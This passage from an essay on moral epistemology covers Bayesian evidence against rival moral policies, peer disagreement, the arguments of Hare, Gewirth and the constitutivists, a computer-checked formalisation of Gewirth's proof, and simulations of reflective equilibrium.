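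### Probabilities that never reach zero

An agent who can neither refute a rival nor ignore it can still collect evidence against it. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.4 for W, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for S. She treats her considered judgements about cases as fallible evidence. The probability that she makes a particular judgement is 0.8 if the correct policy agrees with it and 0.3 if not. She judges that in case 2 one should keep the promise, and that in case 3 one should give.

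To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each policy's starting probability by the probability of each judgement if that policy is correct, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

| Policy | Start | "Keep the promise" | "Give" | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.64 |
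| S | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.4, so D ends with 0.256 / 0.4 = 0.64. W falls to 0.20 after the first judgement. It recovers slightly after the second because W also requires giving.

W still has a probability of 0.24, so it has not been ruled out. More cases like case 2 would lower that probability. Each judgement on which D is right and W is wrong multiplies the odds against W by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Starting from even odds, ten such judgements would bring the odds against W to roughly 18,000 to 1. But no finite number of judgements would bring W's probability to zero. After n judgements, the product for a policy is at least its starting probability times 0.3ⁿ, which is always greater than zero. Dividing by the total cannot make it smaller, because the total is never more than 1.

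She can reach zero in only two ways. She could treat some judgement as infallible, meaning that she could not have made it if W were correct. Or she could give W a probability of zero at the start, and then no evidence could raise it. The calculation already gives zero to every policy except the three in the table. Ross's policy, for example, would have done as well as D if it had been included. She could reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the correct policy is none of those she has listed, but then she needs to know how much to reserve.

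She may not need to reduce the probability of W to zero. At odds of 18,000 to 1 against W, most people would stop worrying about it, and it seems reasonable to call W ruled out when not much is at stake. But that figure assumes that the ten judgements are independent. If they all come from the same upbringing, they may give little more evidence than one judgement would.

In his complaint about contrast classes, Hough points out that a belief can be very probable if the sceptical hypotheses are false, yet not very probable overall. D's probability of 0.64 is conditional in this way, because it is calculated on the assumption that the answer is W, D or S. If the agent thinks, after making her judgements, that there is only a 50% chance that the answer is one of these three, D's overall probability is 0.32.

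We can also include nihilism in the calculation, with a starting probability of 0.1, which scales the three policies down to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18. If, because of the evolutionary story, nihilism predicts each judgement with probability 0.8, the same as D, then the two judgements raise D to 0.54 and nihilism to 0.15. The evidence against W and S doesn't favour D over nihilism. A defender of D should instead argue that nihilism's starting probability ought to be lower, because a story about evolution that predicts exactly the judgements we make, including the one about a slightly larger total, is very specific, and specific stories deserve lower starting probabilities.

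A sceptic might also worry that, even if nihilism is false and one of the three policies is correct, the agent's judgements have nothing to do with which one it is. The two probabilities would then have to be equal instead of 0.8 and 0.3, and her judgements would give her no reason to change her confidence in any of the policies.

### Whether the same evidence can support two policies

Someone else could look at the same two judgements and still prefer W. Suppose a colleague starts with probabilities of 0.8 for W and 0.1 each for D and S, but otherwise agrees with the agent. He ends with about 0.69 for W and 0.23 for D. Has he made a mistake?

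According to the *uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to any given claim. If this is true, at most one of them started with the right probabilities. Those who accept *permissivism* deny uniqueness, so they can say that both are rational. Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, discusses both views as responses to the fact that philosophers have disagreed about some questions for millennia.

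In 2005, Roger White gave what is probably the best argument for uniqueness. Suppose the evidence permits believing either that one should keep the promise or that one should break it. Then it is hard to see why the agent should think about the question, since she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, and that belief would be just as rational. People think carefully about evidence because they expect this to lead them to the truth more often than a pill would. That expectation looks unfounded if the same evidence could just as well have led them to the opposite belief.

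*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* points out that permissivists need only one permissive case to refute uniqueness, because uniqueness is a claim about all cases. The best candidate is the "reasoning room" of Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people have the same evidence but different ways of reasoning about it. Whenever they consider a hypothesis, nine of them reach the true answer and one reaches the false one, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time. It seems rational for each to believe what her own reasoning supports, including the one who turns out to be wrong. Their reasoning is also much more reliable than White's pill, which would be right half the time. Titelbaum and Kopec insist that permissivism does not make every way of reasoning acceptable.

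The example is a good reply to White, but it is hard to apply to ethics. The people in the room know their track record, but nobody has one for judging cases like case 2, because compiling it would require knowing the correct answers.

Defenders of uniqueness can also explain away many apparent examples by saying that one person has evidence the other lacks, that one has made a mistake, or that the evidence supports a single imprecise attitude, such as a probability for W somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The first explanation is especially tempting in ethics. If her feeling that one must keep the promise counts as evidence, and the colleague doesn't share it, they never had the same evidence. But then hardly any two people who disagree about ethics have the same evidence.

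### When an equally informed peer disagrees

Suppose, then, that the colleague is the agent's peer. He knows everything she knows, reasons as well as she does and favours W.

If uniqueness is true and they share the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it. To be entitled to think the mistake is his, she needs a reason other than his disagreement, such as a slip in his reasoning. Without one, she should become less confident in D, and it is hard to see how she could claim to have ruled out W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral scepticism describes a similar problem for people who rely on self-evidence. In its example, Thelma believes that eating meat is not wrong, Louise believes that it is, and each knows what the other thinks. A sceptic finds it implausible that both are justified when neither can offer any reason.

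W and D cannot both be right about case 2, even if, as permissivism allows, their defenders have made no mistake in reasoning. Permissivism therefore offers little comfort, as the reasoning room shows. Exactly one of the ten people in the room is wrong, and a person there begins 90% confident in her answer. She then learns that one particular colleague has reached the opposite answer. One of the two must be wrong, and each is equally likely to be. Her confidence should fall to 50%, even though she reasoned well.

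In ethics, where there is no track record to use in this calculation, a permissivist may be able to keep believing D. But she can't say that the evidence obliges her colleague to give up W. She has ruled out W only by her own standards, and his equally rational standards still favour it.

Further evidence could lead them to agree. With his starting probabilities, three judgements like the one in case 2 would be enough to make him think D more likely than W. But this works only if he shares those judgements, and a convinced utilitarian would say that one should break the promise.

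## Attempts to prove one policy by reason alone

A colleague who doesn't share the agent's judgements might still be persuaded by an argument that starts from something he can't give up, such as his use of the word "ought" or the fact that he acts at all. Several philosophers have tried to build such an argument. If one succeeded, the agent could rule out rival policies by proof, without relying on her judgement about case 2.

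Much of this work was a reaction to emotivism, the view that basic moral judgements express desires and are neither true nor false. Emotivists thought that argument could correct people's beliefs about the facts, but that two people whose basic desires still differed could only try to change each other's feelings. According to *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025), emotivism lost its appeal after the Second World War because many philosophers could not believe this account of the disagreement between the Allies and the Nazis.

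### What "ought" commits a speaker to

R. M. Hare, who returned to Oxford after more than three years as a prisoner of the Japanese, agreed with the emotivists that basic moral judgements are neither true nor false. He thought people could reason about them all the same, because the word "ought" has a logic. His argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) goes roughly like this:

1. Moral judgements are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely says "A ought to do X" accepts the imperative "let A do X", and wants it to happen more than she wants anything that conflicts with it.
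2. Moral judgements are universal. She must make the same judgement about every situation of the same kind, whichever position she would occupy in it.
3. If she fully knows what she would prefer in another person's position, with that person's preferences, then she now has an equally strong preference about what should happen if she were in that position.
4. Once she has considered every position, she therefore has a preference matching each preference of everyone affected. The only thing she can consistently prescribe for all such situations is whatever satisfies those preferences best overall.

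The conclusion is preference utilitarianism. It resembles W, but it adds up satisfied preferences instead of wellbeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives a version of Hare's own example. Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If Ben simply decides to have Ann locked up, we may have no argument against him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which Carl ought to have Ben locked up. Paying Carl back would not free Ben from this commitment, because the principle also covers the imaginary case in which he is in Ann's position.

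The third step weighs the preferences against each other. Suppose Ann's preference for staying out of prison has a strength of 8 and Ben's preference for getting his money has a strength of 5. Once Ben has imagined being Ann, he also has a preference of strength 8 against going to prison in her position. This outweighs his preference for getting his money, so he can't prescribe prison for cases like this one.

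The second step rules out very little by itself. Hare distinguished universal principles, which mention no individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide range of cases. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth" but just as universal. W, D and S are all universal, as is a version of D with a hundred exceptions, so the case for utilitarianism depends on the third step.

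Hare needed that step because of a person he called the fanatic. In an earlier version of the argument, from 1963, he admitted that someone could escape it if he cared so much about an ideal, such as that debtors deserve a hard time, that he would accept prison for himself. Smith thinks Hare was not entitled to use "fanatic" as an insult, since it applies to anyone whose universal desires aren't utilitarian, including the agent who favours D. She says one should keep the promise in case 2, and she would say so even if she were B, who misses out on the larger benefit.

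By 1981 Hare thought he could answer her by treating her ideal as one more preference, which counts only in proportion to its strength. If she lets it override other people's stronger preferences, she is favouring it because it is hers, which Hare regards as a kind of egoism. The only fanatics left are people who really would rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently, and there must be few of them.

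Hare claimed that the third step was true because of what the words mean. That seems wrong. A woman may know that after six drinks she would badly want her car keys, and still want her friends to keep them from her in that situation. She isn't contradicting herself or failing to imagine being drunk. Smith reports that few philosophers accepted the step, and that Hare couldn't easily defend it as a requirement of rationality instead, because Hare also held that basic desires are neither rational nor irrational.

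Hare's argument also depends on people identifying with one another to exactly the right degree. If supposing that I am Napoleon means adopting his wishes completely, I can't prescribe his defeat at Waterloo, however many people want it. If it only means picturing what it was like to be him, his wishes need not count at all. Hare needs everyone's preferences to count in proportion to their strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to see how he could derive this from the logic of "ought" and "I".

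Critics also object to the first step because people often say they ought to do something without intending to do it. Hare replied that such people may be psychologically unable to do it, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense.

Hare conceded that his argument does not apply to an amoralist, someone who makes no moral judgements. In an unpublished paper from around 1950, he imagined himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the Japanese commander not to send sick men to work on the railway. Hare wrote that he could show the commander what he was choosing, but could then "only leave him to choose". A follower of S can escape the argument in the same way, by keeping the benefit and saying nothing about what anyone ought to do. But if he claims that everyone *ought* to do what is best for themselves, he has to accept this from the position of the stranger in case 3,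 who misses a large benefit because someone else keeps a small one.

If the argument were sound, it would come close to fixing a complete policy. It would also discredit the agent's evidence for D, because Hare regarded convictions like hers about promises as useful habits for people who are short of time, with no authority when one can think a case through. But "satisfy preferences" leaves open which preferences count. A man may have wanted for forty years to be buried at sea and now want to be buried on land. If a preference counts for more when more people have it, it seems arbitrary to ignore how long somebody has had it, and then his old wish could outweigh his present one. People also have preferences about what their neighbours eat or do in bed, and preferences they would lose if they knew more. Hare was inclined to count all of these, but called the matter unfinished business. Past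 preferences, preferences about other people's lives and uninformed preferences can each be counted or excluded, which gives eight different policies, and the meaning of "ought" doesn't select one.

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, identifies an important problem in Hare's argument and develops a restricted version of it. He thinks this version puts real constraints on moral judgements, but accepts that it does not establish utilitarianism by itself.

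### From acting for a purpose to having rights

A person can stop saying "ought", but he can't so easily stop acting. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth took action as his starting point in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wanted to show that every agent who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle or contradict himself. Based on the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the steps are these, each of them said by an agent about herself:

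1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and wellbeing to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and wellbeing are necessary goods.
5. I must have freedom and wellbeing.
6. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
7. I have a right to them.
8. Being an agent with purposes is a sufficient ground for this claim, so every agent has the same right.

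"Good" in the second step means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice. Wellbeing has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The next covers whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises. The highest covers whatever expands those abilities, such as education and income.

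Gewirth calls the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and wellbeing of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. If the argument works, it shows that every rational agent must hold that agents have rights to freedom and wellbeing, not that they actually have them. Gewirth thought this was enough, because a rational agent ought to do what he is justified in thinking he ought to do. It would be more than enough for the agent and her colleague, since both would have to accept the principle.

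An agent might try to block the last step by claiming the right on narrower grounds, such as her superior intelligence. Gewirth has a good reply. She would need freedom and wellbeing just as much if she were less intelligent, so she would still have to claim the right. Her claim therefore can't depend on her intelligence.

The sixth step is much harder to defend. Suppose two sailors are in the water after a shipwreck, with a plank that can hold only one of them. Each needs the plank to achieve any purpose at all, so each will try to keep it and resist the other. But neither has to think that the other *should* let go. Each can think "I must have this" because his purposes require it, without thinking "you should not take it", which would imply that the other has a reason to leave it alone.

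Gewirth replies that an agent who denies she has the right must find it acceptable to be left without freedom and wellbeing, which contradicts her judgement that she must have them. But "acceptable" has two senses. The sailor doesn't accept losing the plank in the sense that he will do anything to keep it, though he may still accept that the other man does nothing wrong by grabbing it.

Gewirth calls the right in the seventh step *prudential*, meaning that the agent claims it to protect her own interests. He says it becomes a moral right in the eighth step, when she extends it to everyone. This makes the difficulty worse. If the claim means only that her interests require other people to leave her alone, it follows from the earlier steps. But extending it to everyone then shows only that each agent's interests require others to leave that agent alone, which a follower of S can accept. If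 the claim means that other people have a reason to leave her alone, extending it to everyone does produce a moral principle, but a follower of S can deny that he had to make the claim.

Gewirth's defenders do not think this settles the matter. Gewirth himself replied to his critics at length in *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, a collection of essays about his theory. Beyleveld (1991) then classified the criticisms and tested them against his own reconstruction of the argument. He thinks people resist the argument because they misunderstand its method and logic.

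### What a computer found in Gewirth's proof

People have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, which makes it a natural candidate for mechanical checking. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions.

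Ordinary logic has no symbols for "ought" or "I", so they first had to build them. For "ought" they used a logic of conditional obligations, which have the form "given this, that ought to be the case". For "I" they used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference depends on the speaker. A sentence is valid in Kaplan's sense if it is true no matter who says it or in what situation. Gewirth's argument needs something like this because each agent must be able to work through it in the first person.

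They then wrote axioms for acting on a purpose, needing something for a purpose, goodness, interference, and freedom and wellbeing. By their definition, an agent has a right to something if and only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it.

The proof did not go through on Gewirth's stated premises alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that they had to add or amend three:

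- **Goodness.** Given that something is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be realised, provided that it is possible.
- **Interference.** Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is not actually possible.
- **"Ought implies ought to can."** If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. This strengthens the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".

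Given these, the program can work through the argument from need to right. My freedom and wellbeing are necessarily good for me, so by the goodness axiom they ought to be realised. If they ought to be realised, they ought to be possible. By the interference axiom, they are possible exactly when nobody interferes, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which by definition means that I have a right to them.

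The "ought" enters through the goodness axiom, which is the disputed step. In the axioms, goodness is always goodness for somebody, while obligation isn't relative to anybody's point of view. The goodness axiom therefore moves from what is good for a particular person to what simply ought to be the case. The drowning sailor would reject it, since he thinks it is good for the other man to have the plank but sees no sense in which this ought to happen.

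The interference axiom is also odd. Read literally, it implies that if an illness makes my wellbeing impossible, somebody is interfering with me. But it weakens the argument much less than the goodness axiom does, because one could probably repair it without changing the argument's character.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also checked that their axioms don't contradict each other, which matters because anything follows from contradictory axioms. The program found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms are true. This doesn't show that the axioms are true of agents who have to live alongside each other.

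A laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second, so a critic can no longer complain vaguely of a gap and has to say which premise is false. The program cannot check whether the premises are true or whether they mean what Gewirth meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not defending his theory and chose it to demonstrate their method.

In 2014 András Kornai suggested that Gewirth's principle could keep an artificial general intelligence from violating human rights, because the system would contradict itself if it violated them. Even if every step of the argument were sound, the principle would restrain the system only if it cared about contradicting itself, and people often contradict themselves and carry on acting.

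According to Beyleveld (2012), Gewirth regards the principle as the supreme standard for judging whether any action is permissible, so he intended it to yield a complete policy. He offers three criteria for cases where rights conflict. First, one may interfere with people who are violating the rights of others. Second, the right to whatever is more necessary for action takes priority. Third, one may interfere with people's freedom where this is needed to uphold institutions that the principle requires, as when a judge sentences a murderer.

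By these criteria, Gewirth's theory would rule out all three crude policies. S forbids giving in case 3, even when the stranger needs help to stay alive. D forbids breaking a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident, although the victims' lives are more necessary for action than the appointment is. W requires breaking the promise in case 2 even if the extra good is a luxury for B, who would then have no right to it.

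But the criteria don't settle every conflict. In the trolley problem, everybody stands to lose the same thing, so ranking goods by how necessary they are gives no answer. The computer-checked proof in Isabelle/HOL also doesn't cover the criteria. It shows only that every agent has a right to freedom and wellbeing. Two policies could both include this right and still resolve every conflict between rights in opposite ways.

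Gewirth's conflict with Kant is also a bad sign. Beyleveld notes that Gewirth claims the same status for his principle as Kant claimed for his own, and that Gewirth's principle is incompatible with Kant's rule about never treating people merely as means. Both men thought they had found what reason requires of every agent, so at least one of them was wrong.

### Standards that come with being an agent

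Constitutivists try to avoid Gewirth's gap by finding the moral standard in the idea of an agent. Their general strategy, which Davis (2016) explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, is to judge a thing by what makes it the kind of thing it is. Anyone who understands what a toaster is knows, without any argument about the value of toast, that a toaster which leaves bread cold is a bad one.

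In Christine Korsgaard's view, a person who acts, instead of being pushed around by her impulses, has to unify herself into a single author of what she does. Korsgaard argues that the person can do this only by acting on principles she could will as universal laws, which would make Kant's test a standard for all action. David Velleman starts from a weaker assumption, that people who act are trying to do what makes sense to them. They find this easier among people who also make sense to each other, and he thinks this pushes communities towards something like morality.

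Neither approach looks likely to single out a policy. Someone could will either "always keep promises" or "keep promises unless breaking one would prevent a serious accident" as a universal law. Communities could follow the tendency Velleman describes and still adopt different policies.

Smith, who once claimed that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires and later withdrew the claim, offers the most detailed recent derivation. He begins with a view he wants to overturn, on which people have reason to do whatever they would want if they were well informed and chose effective means, whatever their basic desires happen to be. He restates this as a claim about an ideal agent:

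1. What I have reason to do is what my ideal counterpart would want me to do in my situation.
2. An ideal agent can know whatever is knowable about the world and satisfy whatever desires can be satisfied. She has these abilities *robustly*, meaning that she would keep them if things were somewhat different.
3. Her abilities tomorrow depend on what she does today. She could deceive herself or undermine her own plans. If she avoids this only because she happens not to want to, her abilities are fragile. So an ideal agent must want to have these abilities and must want not to interfere with their use.
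4. Her abilities also depend on other people, who could deceive her, obstruct her or fail to help her. If they merely happen to be kind, her abilities are again fragile. So ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and all of them want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
5. Therefore every agent has a reason to help others have the abilities of an agent, and a reason not to interfere with their use. Beyond that, people have reasons to do whatever they want.

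Smith calls the first two reasons moral because everyone has them, regardless of what they desire. These reasons protect infants and any other creature that can know things and act on its desires, even if it can't reason about morality.

Two steps of Smith's argument look weaker than a proof requires. In the third, Smith says that the desires to have one's abilities and not to interfere with them are the "most straightforward" explanation of how an ideal agent protects herself, but a reliable habit might also explain it. The fourth step has a larger gap, similar to the one in Gewirth's argument. To be secure, I need other people to want not to interfere with me, but it doesn't follow that I must want not to interfere with them. For example, a tyrant surrounded by devoted and incorruptible helpers would be very secure even if he wanted to interfere with others.

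Smith can answer that the tyrant's helpers are not ideal agents, since the tyrant threatens them. But then he needs a reason why an ideal agent's companions must also be ideal, and not just dependable. In earlier work, which Davis quotes, Smith argued that it would be arbitrary for an agent to care about her own abilities and not about those of others who are just like her. Davis notes that this move from oneself to others has long been controversial for constitutivists. A follower of S will not find that difference in concern arbitrary, because he thinks the difference between himself and everybody else is the most important one there is.

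If Smith is right, S is incorrect because moral reasons sometimes outweigh an agent's own interests, and W is incorrect because it takes only wellbeing into account. Smith's principles are still far from a complete policy, as Smith acknowledges. Causing extreme agony interferes with a person's ability to act and causing the faintest twinge does not, but there is no point between them at which interference begins. The weights of the reasons are also vague, because the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most like the mix in a world of ideal agents, and "most like" has no precise meaning. In case 3, the agent has a moral reason to give the benefit to the stranger if it would help the stranger to act, and another reason to keep it if she wants it, but Smith's principles do not determine which is stronger.

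He suggests that further reflection on values such as freedom, equality and respect might make the principles more precise, perhaps completely precise. If some imprecision remains, people may have to choose a precise version and enforce it through social rules. Different societies could then choose different versions without any of them being mistaken.

Davis tries to reduce the vagueness, working from Smith's earlier papers and leaving aside whether constitutivism is true. He looks at cases where helping someone requires interfering. For example, an acquaintance could sign him up for a remedial economics course against his will, which might improve his knowledge of the world but would override his strong desire to spend the summer differently. Davis proposes doing what the person being helped would want if all her attitudes fitted together as well as possible. Her own choice is one of those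 attitudes, even if it was a mistake, and she will probably make plans around it, so he thinks there is a presumption against interfering.

He also defends the stronger thesis that not interfering is always required, but helping only sometimes. In Smith's 2025 paper, the reason to help sometimes outweighs the reason not to interfere, so the two philosophers reach incompatible policies from much the same derivation.

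### Agents and shmagents

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch made an objection that threatens all such arguments. Even if every agent is subject to some standard, a person could reply that she doesn't care about being an agent. She is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or desire the standard comes from. If she needs a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, the constitutivist has not yet provided one, and can't get it from a standard that applies only to agents.

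Chess shows why the question seems fair. The goal of chess is checkmate, and someone who ignores that goal is playing badly or not playing at all. But that goal gives her a reason to pursue checkmate only if she has a reason to play chess.

Constitutivists answer that a person can opt out of chess but not out of agency. Luca Ferrero, who developed this reply in 2009, argues that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which only agents do. She therefore cannot ask the question from outside agency, and she is already subject to the standards she is asking about.

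Enoch objected that a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day can't escape the game, but still has no reason to care about winning, except perhaps to please the guards. He added that the challenge doesn't depend on whether a shmagent could raise it, because an agent can ask whether she herself has any reason to be a *good* agent by the constitutivist's standard. Some constitutivists reply that this question is empty. If having a reason just means meeting the standards of agency, then asking for a reason to meet them is like asking whether the standard metre is really a metre long.

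That reply assumes the constitutivist has correctly described what reasons are, which is part of what Enoch disputes. Still, the point about escape has some force against him, because anyone who demands a reason is already someone who weighs reasons. Hare said something similar about language. When critics asked why the meaning of a word should govern how we live, he answered that if we changed what "ought" means, we would be asking a different question. His answer is less convincing because the amoralist can stop asking "ought" questions altogether and still manage daily life.

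How well the reply works depends on how much the constitutivist builds into the definition of "agent". If an agent is anything that has beliefs and desires and acts on them, then agency is almost inescapable, at least for anyone who asks questions. But Smith derives his moral reasons from the *ideal* agent, who wants everyone to have the abilities of an agent, and it is easy to fall short of that ideal. A woman who wants nothing for other people can notice a bus coming, step out of its way and ask why she should care who else is on the road. She has beliefs and desires and acts on them, so she is an agent and not a shmagent. The same is true of people who live by W, D or S.

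## Testing policies against judgements about cases

Most moral philosophers test principles against judgements about cases rather than look for a proof that every agent would have to accept. When a principle and a judgement clash, they revise whichever seems less credible. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed this method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls brought it into ethics and named it *reflective equilibrium*. McPherson calls it the most widely accepted method in ethics, though he thinks many people who invoke it mean little more than removing contradictions from their beliefs.

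A fuller version goes like this:

1. The agent collects her *considered judgements*, the ones she makes when she can concentrate and that stay stable over time. They can be about single cases or about general matters. Rawls thought people have them at every level of generality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out.
2. She looks for principles that imply as many of these judgements as possible.
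3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them. Neither has the final word.
4. She repeats the second and third steps until everything fits.

Philosophers call the result *narrow* reflective equilibrium. In the *wide* version, her principles and judgements also have to fit her background theories, for example about human psychology or what promises are for.

### Two rounds with W and D

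Suppose the agent starts by judging that one should keep the promise in case 2, give to the stranger in case 3, and miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident.

In the first round she tries W, which fits her judgements about the stranger and the accident but requires breaking the promise in case 2. She is sure that breaking it would be wrong, so she replaces W with D. In the second round she notices that D forbids missing the appointment, which she can't believe, so she adds an exception for serious harm. Her policy now fits all three judgements and looks a lot like Ross's.

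Suppose instead that she starts with D and thinks about the accident first. She gives up D and adopts W, which handles the accident and the stranger without exceptions. By the time she reaches case 2, W has passed every other test, and the options in that case differ by one unit of good in a thousand. She decides that her judgement about the case was mistaken, and her remaining beliefs again fit together.

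Background theories might help her choose, but different theories can support different choices. She has a reason to distrust her judgement about case 2 if she agrees with Hare that convictions about promises are just useful habits, but a reason to trust it if she thinks a promise gives the other person a claim that only he can waive.

Rawls allowed that more than one conception might survive the process of reflective equilibrium. Freivogel (2023) notes in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* that Rawls asked whether the result is unique but declined to speculate.

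### A model that keeps score

It is hard to say how often such paths diverge while the method remains a metaphor. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a finite set of sentences and their negations, with fixed facts about which imply which. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may contradict each other in ways she hasn't noticed. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, together with everything that follows from them.

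The agent tries to maximise a score:

Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

A, for *account*, is high when the theory implies all of her commitments and little else. S, for *systematicity*, is high when a few principles imply many sentences. F, for *faithfulness*, is high when she has kept the commitments she started with. The three weights add up to 1. She picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. She breaks ties at random. The process always stops, because there are finitely many positions and she never moves to one with a lower score.

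The test topic has seven sentences. Beisbart and colleagues give them no content, but we can read two of them as rival principles, "never break a promise" and "always produce the most wellbeing", and the other five as judgements:

| Judgement | Promise principle | Wellbeing principle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a promise to a dying friend | implies it | silent |
| Keep the promise in case 2 | implies it | denies it |
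| Keep a promise when that does the most good | implies it | implies it |
| Miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident | denies it | implies it |
| Give in case 3 | silent | implies it |

(The wellbeing principle is silent about the dying friend because the judgement doesn't mention the consequences.)

Suppose the agent starts out accepting all five judgements, as Ross might. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the formulas give these scores:

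| Where she ends up | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise principle alone | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| Wellbeing principle alone | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| All five judgements, each as its own principle | 1 | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 |

The first two are tied for the highest possible score, and chance determines which she reaches. In one she concludes that she must keep the appointment and let the accident happen, and in the other she breaks the promise in case 2. If she had started out believing that she must keep the appointment, and her other four judgements had been the same, only the promise principle would have had the highest score.

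Ross's position ranks below the single principles because it needs five principles. It would rank above them only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. Ross thought that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic", so he would presumably reject the weights used here.

Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, offers a reason to value simplicity. Suppose there are ten possible duties. If they have nothing in common, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations that might be real. If a single feature explains all duties, and there are ten candidates for that feature, there are only ten possibilities. A single-feature theory that fits the facts about which duties are real therefore makes those facts about a hundred times more likely than the pluralist theory does, and this advantage can outweigh a few conflicts with fallible judgements. But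 the calculation assumes that a pluralist would find all 1,024 combinations equally likely, which Ross would not, since he thought the duty to keep promises self-evident. Zhao also points out that the argument works only if there are moral truths for the theory to match, so people who deny that such truths exist need some other reason to prefer simple theories.

### How often different starting points lead to the same end

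Beisbart and colleagues ran their model from 500 random starting points, and in 95% of the runs the agent reached the highest score available to her. The score measures how well an agent does by her own standard, so two agents can both do perfectly and still disagree.

Freivogel tested whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. He generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences, each with two random starting points. He counted only *full* equilibria, in which no other position scores higher and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. About half of the starting points (13,621 of 26,000) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one, and the other 23% led to more than one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs (27%).

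The rate of agreement depends on the weights:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start leads to one end | Two starts lead to the same end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% |

In the model, agents agreed more when they gave more weight to having a systematic theory, and less when they gave more weight to their initial opinions. But both agents in a pair always used the same weights. Real people also disagree about how much simplicity matters, which can lead them to different conclusions. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) later compared four versions of the model. The results depended so heavily on the set-up and the weights that the paper drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

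Freivogel also looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. With the middle row's weights, 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. This is progress, but some of it may have come only from agents removing contradictions within their own sets, because a set that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set.

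Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel ran the process on 30 topics, from all 2,186 possible starting points. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium and there were only 22 different end points, so the process narrows the possibilities a lot. But in every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one end point, and so did its negation.

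These simulations are a rough guide to ethics at best. Real people share far more judgements than randomly generated agents do, which should help them agree. They also have to deal with far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel doubts that the method would do better with more. He concludes that we should accept that different people can be justified in holding different views. His conclusion is about justification, so it leaves open whether only one of those views is correct.

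Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic result with a different model, in which agents meet cases one at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule is a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For example, an agent's rule for when one may break a promise might be centred on YYYN and allow one difference. She then meets NYYY, which differs from the centre in two features, and feels sure that the rule should cover it. She can move the centre to YYYY or to NYYN. These changes are equally small, but the new rules disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases.

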